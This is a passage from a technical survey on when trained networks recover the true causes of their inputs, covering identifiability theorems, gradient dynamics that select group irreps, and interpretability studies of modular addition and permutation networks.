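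All four theorems assume that a continuous, invertible process turns causes into inputs, that the encoder is continuous, and that a linear classifier reads the layer. The first theorem uses the same comparison of odds as the result of Reizinger and colleagues, but it does not require clusters on a sphere. It does not cover combinations of causes that do not affect the labels. For example, if no label depends on hue, the network may discard hue or encode it in any form.

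A linear code with fewer than n′ dimensions has to send some direction in the space of causes to zero, even though the label probabilities vary along it. Zhou and Klindt show that such a code could be optimal only if the classifier gave every class the same probability, but even a slightly informative code does better than that. To test the threshold, they set n′ to 8 and varied the code's dimension m from 2 to 10. Below eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder achieved a lower loss than a linear one for all three distributions of causes they tried. With eight or more, both came close to the true probabilities.

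The fourth theorem shows how a layer can hold more causes than it has dimensions. Suppose three causes have directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, and only one cause is active at a time. Each nonzero point in the code then lies on the line of exactly one cause, so the point identifies which cause is active. If two causes could be active at once, several combinations could produce the same point. The *spark* of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The matrix whose columns are these three directions has a spark of three. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two different combinations of at most k causes produce the same point.

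The theorem assumes that the matrix through which the causes affect the labels has this property, and proves that the best network preserves it. Recovering the causes from the code still requires knowing their directions. Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 causes in eight dimensions. When they supplied the directions, a sparse method recovered the causes almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear readout explained only about half of the variance. A dictionary-learning method that had to find the directions reached a correlation of about 0.86 with one active cause, and did notably worse with two or three. The encoder was linear and received the causes directly, so the test did not cover the harder step of inverting a nonlinear process. Zhou and Klindt offer the theorem as a reason why sparse autoencoders can work, but how well these work on real models has to be tested separately.

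### Why an economical code may separate the causes

The remaining theorem shows how limits on activations can turn a linear mix into one cause per unit. It assumes that the class is drawn first and the causes are then drawn independently from exponential distributions whose means depend on the class. The classes must be equally common, and the product of the means must be the same for each. Among the networks with the lowest cross-entropy, it concerns those with the smallest average squared activation. The total variance of the activations within classes is fixed, so a network cannot reduce this average simply by scaling all its activations down.

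Consider a unit that computes az₁ + bz₂, where the two causes have means r₁ and r₂ within a class. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so the unit's variance is a²r₁² + b²r₂². The square of its average activation is

(ar₁ + br₂)² = a²r₁² + b²r₂² + 2abr₁r₂.

The fixed variance accounts for the first two terms, so mixing adds a penalty of 2abr₁r₂. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the unit's activation would then be negative whenever the corresponding cause was strong enough. The penalty therefore disappears only if a or b is zero.

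Such separation does not require independent causes. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied linear autoencoders, networks that encode their inputs linearly and then reconstruct them. The networks must keep their activations non-negative and reconstruct their inputs perfectly, while minimizing the squares of their activations and weights. They call a code *modular* if each unit depends on at most one cause.

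Suppose two uncorrelated causes, z₁ and z₂, have mean zero and range from −1 to 1, and each unit's penalty is the square of the constant it adds to stay non-negative. A unit for one cause needs a constant of 1, so two separate units have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If both causes can be at −1 together, a unit for the sum z₁ + z₂ needs a constant of 2 and has a penalty of 4, which is higher than the total for separate units. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1 and has a penalty of 1, which is lower. The two options have equal penalties when the lowest value of the sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

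The general condition depends on the extreme values and the pairwise correlations of the causes. The best code is modular if and only if, for every choice of weights w,

(min Σ wⱼzⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨zⱼzₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min zⱼ)².

Here each cause has mean zero and a sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The minima are taken over the data, the angle brackets denote averages, and the middle sum covers all pairs of different causes. The condition holds even for correlated causes if the data include every corner (every combination of the causes' extreme values). Removing a single corner can make a mixed code optimal.

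Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. They trained networks to report which of nine regions of an image contained a lit pixel, and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. With non-negative activations and penalties on energy, the hidden layer separated the two answers. Removing combinations at the corners of the 9 × 9 table of regions and positions caused the layer to mix the answers, but removing those on the diagonal did not. Without the penalties and the non-negativity, the network did not separate the answers even with all combinations present.

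The team also extended the sufficient part of the condition to variables with several dimensions, such as angles on a circle, which suggests how it applies to position and hue. If most shapes on the left are red but all combinations of position and hue still occur, an efficient code should represent the two separately. If every shape on the left is red, some combinations are missing, and a code that mixes the two may be more efficient.

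In another simulation, they trained a network to track three objects with correlated positions, and each unit encoded just one object. When they analysed the units as if only two objects existed, units for the third appeared to mix the other two. A unit that looks mixed may therefore encode a single cause that the person inspecting the network has not considered.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to inputs that are linear mixes of the causes. The best code recovers the causes if and only if the data spread widely enough to enclose an ellipse whose shape depends on the mixing. If two causes affect the inputs in similar ways, the penalty on weights favours encoding them together, which can mix causes that would otherwise separate. In some cases the penalty has the opposite effect. The proof rewrites the problem in terms of how similar the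 activations are for each pair of inputs. With more units than data points, the problem is convex in these similarities, so every local optimum is a global one.

### From the best possible network to a trained one

Training adjusts weights, not similarities, and it stops before reaching an exact optimum. In synthetic tests by Reizinger and colleagues with five causes and 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance in the causes. It explained 82.1% with 20 causes and 65.5% with five causes in tighter clusters. All three settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data, so the shortfalls must come from finite data or imperfect training. However, replacing the assumed distribution with a normal one barely affected the result.

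Zhou and Klindt measured the same gap for codes with one cause per unit. They trained networks with five causes and non-negative activations for a million updates, from ten random starting points. They scored each network by the average correlation between each cause and its matching unit. They varied *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and so stands in for the energy cost.

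| Weight decay | Runs reaching a score of 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The last column includes only runs that reached 0.90. Without weight decay, the networks still recovered the causes almost perfectly up to a linear mix, but nothing in the loss favours the low-energy code, so the theorem does not predict separate units. With weight decay at 0.03, even a network whose activations could be negative scored 0.968, so in this setting non-negative activations mattered less than the theorem might suggest. The sign of the causes mattered much more. When the researchers flipped each cause's sign half the time, the score fell to 0.049.

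A network with low loss may not be close to the code these theorems describe. The proofs require correct odds between every pair of classes, including classes that are very unlikely for a given input. Suppose a class has a true probability of one in a million and the network gives it one in a hundred million. Its log-odds are off by 4.6, but the loss rises by only about four millionths. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies the general problem and finds that models with similar output distributions need not have similar internal representations. Whether they do depends on how one measures both kinds of similarity, so identifiability results may need further assumptions to hold approximately.

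Rare inputs raise a similar problem for the results on range. A single corner point can determine the best code only because the theory requires perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed to accept some error to save energy ignores very improbable points. Whether a combination occurs often enough to affect training may therefore matter more than whether it occurs at all.

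For real models the evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true causes. Zhou and Klindt reasoned that if units recover real causes, the most interpretable units in one network should have close counterparts in others. They measured how consistently each unit responded to similar inputs, and how strongly it correlated with its best match in a second network. The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. The relation was weaker among three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between the two measures were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. Shared causes would produce this pattern, but similar architectures and training data could also produce it by leading networks to the same convenient features.

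## Which symmetry components does gradient training select?

A theory of the best possible network is not enough to predict which network training produces, as the effect of weight decay on Zhou and Klindt's networks showed. That prediction requires following how the weights change from their random starting values. Researchers have done this most fully for *group composition*, a task in which a network receives two elements of a group and must name their product. For example, in the group Z₅ × Z₃ of position and hue shifts, the product of (2, 1) and (4, 2) is (1, 0), because the first entries are added modulo 5 and the second modulo 3.

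In this task, researchers know the symmetry group exactly, can list every question (225 for a group of 15 elements), and can compare trained weights with a complete list of irreducible components. Every finite commutative group is a direct product of cyclic groups, so the task includes both addition modulo n and bitwise XOR, where every factor is Z₂. The proofs below concern irreducible components. Whether a network also separates the product factors depends on which of these components it selects.

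### The network and the assumptions

He and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has three weight vectors with one number per group element: θ¹ for the first input, θ² for the second and ξ for the possible answers. The inputs are *one-hot*, meaning that each group element has its own input unit. The neuron therefore just looks up θ¹(g₁) and θ²(g₂), adds them and squares the result. The score of a possible answer j is

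score(j) = (1/M) Σₘ aₘ ξₘ(j) (θ¹ₘ(g₁) + θ²ₘ(g₂))²,

where M is the number of neurons and aₘ is a positive scale for neuron m. The square matters because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy, which combines the two inputs. Marchetti and colleagues prove that no linear network can solve the task.

The proof assumes that the network trains on the complete table of pairs, so it doesn't cover generalization to unseen pairs. It replaces gradient descent with *gradient flow*, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. It also splits training into two stages. In the first, each weight vector starts in a random direction and can turn but not change length, while the scales stay fixed at a small value. In the second, the directions are frozen and only the scales change.

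Small scales keep all the scores near zero at first, so every answer has nearly the same probability. The loss is then almost linear in the scores, and reducing it means raising the right answer's score relative to the average score. The main theorem concerns this simplified loss. He and colleagues show that the weights follow nearly the same path under the true loss for any fixed training time, if the scales are small enough. But their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, and the theorem describes the limit of infinite time, so the bound doesn't show that the theorem holds for the true loss.

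### From weights to frequencies

A weight vector assigns a number to each group element, so it is a function on the group. The *group Fourier transform* writes such a function as a sum of irreducible components. For a function w on the 15 states, the coefficient at frequencies k and l is

ŵ(k, l) = (1/15) Σ w(p, h) exp(−2πi (kp/5 + lh/3)),

with the sum running over all positions p and hues h. Multiplying each coefficient by its irrep and adding the results gives back w. A function that depends only on hue has nonzero coefficients only where k = 0. A function that is 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere has coefficients of equal size, 1/15, at all 15 frequency pairs.

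Because the weights are real, each frequency pair combines with its negative (its conjugate) to form one cosine wave with an amplitude and a phase. Apart from the constant, each weight vector is therefore a sum of seven waves, three pure and four mixed.

In these coordinates the simplified loss falls apart into separate pieces, one for each neuron. The terms θ¹(g₁)² and θ²(g₂)² contribute nothing, because each depends on one input only and cannot favour the right answer over the average one. The product term survives only where all three weight vectors have the same frequency. Training therefore increases the quantity

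Ω = Σ |θ̂¹(k, l)| |θ̂²(k, l)| |ξ̂(k, l)| cos(φ₁ + φ₂ − ψ),

which He and colleagues call the neuron's energy. The sum covers all components except the constant, and φ₁, φ₂ and ψ are the phases of the three coefficients at (k, l).

### Why one component survives

The components compete because each weight vector has a fixed length. If the phases already agree and the three vectors have the same amplitudes, a component with amplitude α contributes α³ to the energy, while the α² must sum to a constant, say 1. A neuron with only one component then has an energy of 1, while one split equally between two components has an energy of 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71.

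An equal division is therefore unstable. In this special case, the ratio of two amplitudes changes according to

d/dt ln(α₁/α₂) = c (α₁ − α₂), with c > 0,

so the larger one pulls ahead and the component that is largest at the start wins. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery whose tickets are the initial weights. They also show that the phases of a single component come into agreement exponentially fast.

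A random start does not meet the conditions of this special case, so the general proof goes another way. It classifies every point where the flow could come to rest and eliminates all but one kind:

- *Negative energy.* While the energy is negative, any difference in size between the three vectors' coefficients keeps growing. Since the vectors have fixed lengths, this cannot go on forever. The flow could settle at such a point only if the differences were exactly zero from the start, which has probability zero. A related argument excludes points where only the constant remains.
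- *Several active components, or zero energy with any active component.* These points are saddles. The energy is level there, but it rises in at least one direction. Only an infinitely thin set of starting weights leads into a saddle, so a random start avoids them with probability one.
- *Positive energy in a single component.* This is the only kind left, and so every neuron ends with one irrep and its conjugate.

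The theorem holds for every finite group. For an irrep made of d × d matrices, the Fourier coefficients are also d × d matrices. He et al. prove that the surviving matrices have rank one, so all the rows of each matrix are multiples of a single row. The matrices also align across layers, with ξ̂ proportional to the product θ̂²θ̂¹. For commutative groups, the coefficients are single numbers, and the alignment reduces to ψ = φ₁ + φ₂.

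The team tested this on a non-commutative group of 21 elements with three one-dimensional and two three-dimensional irreps. Each of the 20 neurons they display kept only one irrep and its conjugate. During training, the second singular value of the surviving matrices shrank towards zero relative to the first, so these matrices approached rank one.

### A majority vote

No neuron with a single component can solve the whole task reliably. Write A(g) for the angle 2π(kp/5 + lh/3) that a neuron's frequencies assign to a group element g. With aligned phases, the product of the three cosines contains the term

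cos(A(j) − A(g₁) − A(g₂)),

which is largest when j is the right answer. But a neuron with a pure hue component gives the same value to all five answers with the right hue. A neuron with a mixed component can tell all 15 answers apart, although some wrong answers come close to the right one. The product also contains terms that depend on the neuron's phases.

Both problems disappear in a large and varied population. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the terms that depend on them cancel. If all 14 nontrivial components are equally common, the remaining cosines add to 14 for the right answer and −1 for each wrong one. He and colleagues prove that random initialization produces this even spread for commutative groups if both inputs share one set of weights and no nontrivial irrep is its own conjugate. For a product of cyclic groups, the second condition means that every factor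 has odd size.

When the weights are shared, the squared terms have phases that match the output's, so they no longer cancel. They produce false peaks at g₁ + g₁ and g₂ + g₂, which are (4, 2) and (3, 1) for the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2). Each false peak is half as high as the peak at the right answer, so the network still answers correctly. In the second stage of training, the growing scales widen the gap and the loss approaches zero. For non-commutative groups, He and colleagues have to assume that the vote gives the right answer, though it did in their experiments.

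*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), an earlier paper by four of the five researchers, established the same pattern for addition modulo a prime. In 2023, Morwani and colleagues had studied the end point of training and shown that networks built from single-frequency neurons maximize the *margin*, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The pattern also seems to hold when some of the proof's assumptions are dropped. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports distorted versions of the same waves in the lowest layer of two- to four-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

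### Learning one component at a time

In the proof of He and colleagues, the competitions in all neurons happen at the same time. Marchetti and colleagues instead study a network whose initial weights are close to zero, which learns the components one after another. The network receives k group elements and is trained with squared error to output the code of their product. Each element's code is the same vector x with its entries permuted by that element. If x has one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, the codes are one-hot.

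The analysis uses *alternating gradient flow*, a framework that Kunin and colleagues introduced in 2025 and had already applied to adding two numbers on a cyclic group. Neurons with weights near zero hardly affect the output, so the loss barely changes while they turn slowly towards whichever component would most reduce the remaining error. Then some of them grow quickly and the loss drops. This cycle repeats, which gives the loss curve the shape of a staircase.

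Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next component to attract neurons is the one with the highest value of

|x̂(ρ)|^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

among those not yet learned. Here x̂(ρ) is the Fourier coefficient of x at the irrep ρ (for a matrix, |x̂(ρ)| is its largest singular value), and n is the dimension of the irrep. C is 1 for irreps that are their own conjugates and 2 for the others. On Z₅ × Z₃, all nontrivial components have the same n and C, so only the size of the coefficient matters. The encoding then determines the order completely.

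For other groups, the formula gives higher scores to lower-dimensional irreps, and the gap widens for longer sequences. The symmetries of a triangle have a one-dimensional irrep that distinguishes rotations from reflections and a two-dimensional one that also captures the angle. With a one-hot code, the first scores 1 at any sequence length, while the second scores 0.71 for two elements and 0.25 for five. In experiments with sequences of two to five elements, the delay between learning the two components grew with sequence length.

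He and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their networks, trained on the 24 permutations of four objects, larger irreps ended up with more neurons. A random weight vector has more of its length in a large irrep, so that irrep starts with an advantage when irreps compete for each neuron. Both results can be true, because one concerns the order in which components appear and the other concerns the share of neurons each component gets.

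In their theory, Marchetti and colleagues assume that neurons stay with their component while they grow, and they support this with measurements and a partial proof. The staircase also depends on the activation function. ReLU networks behaved much like the theory's polynomial ones. With two inputs, networks using tanh, which has no squared term near zero, learned several components more or less at once.

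### The cost of long sequences

A network with one hidden layer pays heavily for longer sequences, because it has to multiply k quantities using units that can only raise sums to a power. Two quantities take two such units, since

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

and k quantities take 2^(k−1). For a cyclic group, Marchetti and colleagues derive a sufficient width of

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊|G|/2⌋ neurons.

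For our 15 states, the formula gives 42 neurons for two elements and 672 for five. Results from 2,205 training runs were consistent with it.

Deeper networks avoid the exponential scaling because they can combine elements two at a time. A recurrent network can do this in sequence with a width independent of k, and a layered network can do it in parallel with about log k layers. These solutions were constructed by hand, and nobody has proved that gradient descent finds them. However, Marchetti and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the product of two equal cyclic groups. The networks learned one irrep at a time, and the matrix that carries information from step to step split approximately into one block per irrep.

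### Are these components the task's factors?

An irrep belongs to a product factor only if it is pure, and most irreps of a product group are mixed. A product of two cyclic groups of sizes m and n has mn − 1 nontrivial irreps. Of these, m − 1 are pure for the first factor, n − 1 are pure for the second, and the remaining (m − 1)(n − 1) are mixed.

He and colleagues do not distinguish between pure and mixed components, but their theorem implies that if each neuron's component is uniformly random among the nontrivial ones, the expected share of neurons with a mixed component equals the share of nontrivial irreps that are mixed.

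| Group | Nontrivial irreps | Pure | Mixed | Expected share of mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₃ × Z₅ | 14 | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| Z₇ × Z₁₁ | 76 | 16 | 60 | 79% |
| Z₇ × Z₁₃ | 90 | 18 | 72 | 80% |
| Z₃ × Z₅ × Z₇ | 104 | 12 | 92 | 88% |

Most neurons should therefore respond to a combination of factors, like the code that puts position and hue on one circle. The same training process that separates the irreps almost perfectly leaves most neurons entangled across the product factors.

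This count is an inference, but the main example of He and colleagues tests it directly. They trained a 1,024-neuron network on Z₃ × Z₅ and found that the seven conjugate pairs occurred almost equally often. Four of the seven pairs are mixed, so about 585 neurons should have mixed components.

Nothing in the setup identifies position and hue as separate factors. A one-hot code makes every two group elements equally different, so two shifts of hue are no more similar than a shift of hue and a shift of position. The energy and the random initialization both treat all the nontrivial components of a commutative group alike. The same network with the same inputs could equally be learning addition modulo 15, a task defined without position or hue.

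A factored solution does exist. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) points out that one can train a separate network on each cyclic factor and join them into a larger one. In the voting scheme, this means using only the six pure components of Z₅ × Z₃. The cosines then add up to 6 for the right answer, 3 for an answer with only the position right, 1 for one with only the hue right and −2 for the rest. The network would always be correct, but its margin would be 3 over six components, or 0.5 per component. With all 14 components, the margin is 15, or about 1.07 per component. The mixed components therefore make the network more confident for the same number of neurons, so further training to reduce the loss does not favor dropping them.

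In non-commutative product groups, training could favor either mixed or pure components. A mixed irrep of such a group combines an irrep from each factor, and its dimension is the product of theirs. If larger irreps take up more neurons, as He and colleagues observed, mixed components would gain a further advantage. In the regime of Marchetti and colleagues, where smaller irreps are learned first, many pure components would appear before the larger mixed ones. Neither team tested either prediction for these groups.

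### Tests with composite moduli

Addition modulo a composite number offers another test. Addition modulo 91, for example, is composition in Z₇ × Z₁₃. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on this task from 100,000 random starts learned uniformly distributed frequencies, as did networks trained modulo 89, which is prime and has no such factors. By the count above, 80% of the frequencies modulo 91 are mixed. The researchers had expected networks to exploit the factorization, and early results had seemed to support this.

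Unlike the network in the proof by He and colleagues, these networks learned their own input codes instead of receiving one-hot vectors, and they used far fewer frequencies. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, a network learns essentially all the frequencies, about n/2 for addition modulo n. With learned input codes or more layers, the number grows only with the logarithm of n. The researchers prove that this many random frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin, but they do not know why learned codes or extra layers reduce the number.

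Each of the 45 frequencies modulo 91 appeared in about 10,000 of the 100,000 networks, an average of four or five frequencies per network. If frequencies occurred independently, roughly a third of networks would have no pure component, meaning one that depends only on the remainder modulo 7 or only on the remainder modulo 13. Only about one in ten would have at least one pure component for each factor. This estimate is rough because the researchers found that certain combinations are less likely. A frequency and its double, for example, tend not to appear in the same network. But the estimate suggests that a small network can add correctly modulo 91 without any component that represents the remainder modulo 7 alone.

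For addition modulo 66, however, where the group is Z₂ × Z₃ × Z₁₁, all the architectures tested favoured frequencies that share a divisor with 66. Such a frequency depends only on the remainder modulo a smaller divisor of 66, so the network can treat numbers with the same remainder as exactly equivalent. Frequencies 22 and 33, which are pure for Z₃ and Z₂ respectively, also needed noticeably fewer neurons than the others. But a frequency can share a divisor with 66 without being pure. Frequency 11, for example, depends on the remainder modulo 6, so it mixes Z₂ with Z₃. The uniformity theorem does not cover this group, because 66 is even and frequency 33 is its own conjugate. The preference for exact equivalence may therefore favour some product factors, particularly small ones, but it is not a general tendency to separate them.

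### How the encoding changes the answer

One-hot inputs hide the factors, and other encodings can reveal them. Suppose the vector x in the setup of Marchetti and colleagues is a sum of a part that depends on position and a part that depends on hue,

x(p, h) = u(p) + v(h),

where u and v each have mean zero. At a mixed frequency pair, with k and l both nonzero, its coefficient is

Σₚ u(p) e^(−2πikp/5) · Σₕ e^(−2πilh/3) + Σₚ e^(−2πikp/5) · Σₕ v(h) e^(−2πilh/3).

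The second sum in the first product adds the corners of a triangle, and the first sum in the second product adds the corners of a pentagon, each centred on the origin. Both sums are zero, so both products are zero, and the encoding has no power on any mixed component.

Such an encoding can meet the conditions of the theory by Marchetti and colleagues. The theory requires x to have mean zero, which follows from the means of u and v. It also requires each Fourier coefficient to be either invertible or zero, which always holds for a commutative group because every coefficient is a single number. The components with nonzero coefficients must also have different scores. This holds for almost every choice of u and v, since only the two position waves and the one hue wave need to differ in size. The theory then predicts that the network learns these three waves in order of size and stops, without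 learning any mixed components.

For example, let u be 1 at position 0 and v be 1 at hue 0, with zeros elsewhere, and subtract the mean from each. Without the factor of 1/15, the coefficients are 3 for both position waves and 5 for the hue wave, so the network should learn hue first. The two position waves tie, which is not allowed under the theory, but slightly uneven values of u would give them different coefficients.

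In this setup the encoding also determines the targets, so the network never has to produce a mixed component. Even if it had to choose among 15 separate labels, mixed components could not help a network with one hidden layer of squared units find the answer. Each unit multiplies at most two input quantities, and a mixed wave of the sum (p₁ + p₂, h₁ + h₂) requires multiplying four, one for each position and each hue. Such a network would have to rely on the pure components, which are enough for perfect accuracy. Neither paper tests this case.

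The difference between the two encodings can be subtle. For example, an image might have five cells in a row and three colour channels, with one cell fully red, green or blue and the others black. Only one of its 15 pixel values is 1 and the rest are 0, so it is a one-hot code for the combination of position and hue. A person sees a coloured square at a certain place, but a network of the kind He and colleagues analyse should mostly learn mixed components from such images. By contrast, a caption that gives position and colour as separate words is an additive code, with one group of units for each factor.

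Many encodings lie between these extremes, with strong pure components and weaker mixed ones. The ordering rule predicts that the network learns the pure components first, so when training stops would affect how well the network separates the factors. Marchetti and colleagues also warn that a network may never learn components with very small coefficients.

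## Do researchers who take apart the same trained network find the same components?

Proofs about group composition predict that each neuron settles on a single irreducible component, but they don't establish whether people can recognize these components in a trained network. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams tested this by taking apart small networks trained on the same tasks. The main tasks were addition modulo a prime and the composition of permutations of five objects. Neither task's group splits as a direct product, so the evidence concerns irreps and subgroups, not product factors. Mathematicians understand both groups completely, so any disagreement between the teams had to come from how they interpreted the networks.

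### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). A transformer's attention layers mix information between the positions of a sequence, in proportions that depend on the symbols there. This network had one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

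The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it failed on unseen pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

The team concluded that the trained network adds numbers by rotating a circle. With wₖ = 2πk/113, the steps are:

1. The input layer turns a and b into the cosines and sines of wₖa and wₖb, for a few frequencies k.
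2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of wₖ(a + b), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

The sum of the cosines is highest at the right answer, as in the majority vote among single-component neurons. The network used only five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula in step 3, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the real scores with the formula lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

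Because the team knew the frequencies, they could track them through training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies present and again with only those five removed. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation algorithm, and finally lost its memorized answers as weight decay shrank the weights that held them. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the last phase, so the components had formed before anyone could have detected them from the test results.

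### Clocks and pizzas

More than one algorithm can use the same frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. Both begin by placing a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb.

The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying cosines and sines, and gives answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

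The Pizza takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It then doubles the angle of this average with the help of absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For example, on a 12-hour dial with angles measured from 0, the pairs 9 + 5 and 0 + 2 both make 2. The average of the first pair is at 210 degrees and that of the second is at 30, on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, while attention is better suited to multiplication.

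The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network trained modulo 59, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

The researchers distinguished the Clock and Pizza algorithms mainly by whether the right answer's score depends on a − b. Their measure of independence from a − b was 0.17 in a network with constant attention and 0.85 in a standard transformer. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the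 other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock algorithm.

These labels cover only some of the networks. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% met the team's criterion for circular input codes, and for two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. However, the criterion was strict, requiring the four main directions of variation to be almost pure waves. A network with two circles of equal size could fail because the standard method for finding these directions may mix the two circles.

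Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues and analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together. Before the ReLU, each neuron's input is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group form a disc, as in the Pizza. If they vary independently, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle. In both downloaded networks the inputs formed discs, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance, and statistics from hundreds of other networks were consistent with this. The team concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

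However, the two studies measured different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mainly on the signals entering the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues compared scores and gradients. Two networks can be similar on one of these measures and differ on the other. Both teams found the same kind of component, frequencies, but disagreed about how the network combines them.

### Permutations as matrices

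For permutations, the teams disagreed about the components too. The group S₅ contains the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. It has seven irreps: the constant, the sign (1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number), two irreps with four dimensions, two with five and one with six. One of the four-dimensional irreps, called the standard irrep, describes how permutations move five equidistant points in four-dimensional space.

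Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose permutations by multiplying the matrices of an irrep ρ:

1. The input layer turns permutations a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons compute the product ρ(a)ρ(b), which equals ρ(ab).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

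The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrix is then the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the proposal generalizes the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The correlation between the network's scores and the predicted traces, which they call *logit similarity*, was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Traces of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations can be added, and the two irreps together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the unexplained part of the scores did not change the loss. Each active neuron used only one irrep, with 119 using the standard and seven using the sign. The other two neurons were never active.

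The evidence for multiplication inside the network was less direct. In the standard neurons, the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while the separate inputs ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 76.7%. But removing the ρ(ab) component raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues also examined *universality*, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Across 50 random seeds, the networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps, less often the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones, and never the six-dimensional one. The number of irreps learned also varied. They therefore rejected strong universality, in which every network learns the same components, and accepted a weak form, in which each network selects somewhat arbitrarily from a shared family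 of components. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover which irreps a network uses only after training it.

### Permutations as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture but reached a different conclusion. They used 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects.

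Their explanation relies on *cosets*. Given a subgroup H and a group element g, the left coset gH consists of all products gh with h in H, and the right coset Hg consists of all products hg. The left cosets of H split the group into non-overlapping classes of equal size, and so do the right cosets. In the group of position and hue shifts, Z₅ × Z₃, the position subgroup has three cosets, each containing the five shifts that change hue by a particular amount. In S₅, the 24 permutations that leave a given object in place form a subgroup with five left cosets, each containing the permutations that send that object to a particular place.

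Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two successive shuffles of five cards move the card in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves this card to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place m′ to place 5. The card from place 1 therefore ends in place 5 exactly when m = m′. To detect this, the neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtract the value for m from the value for m′. The result is zero if and only if the card ends in place 5.

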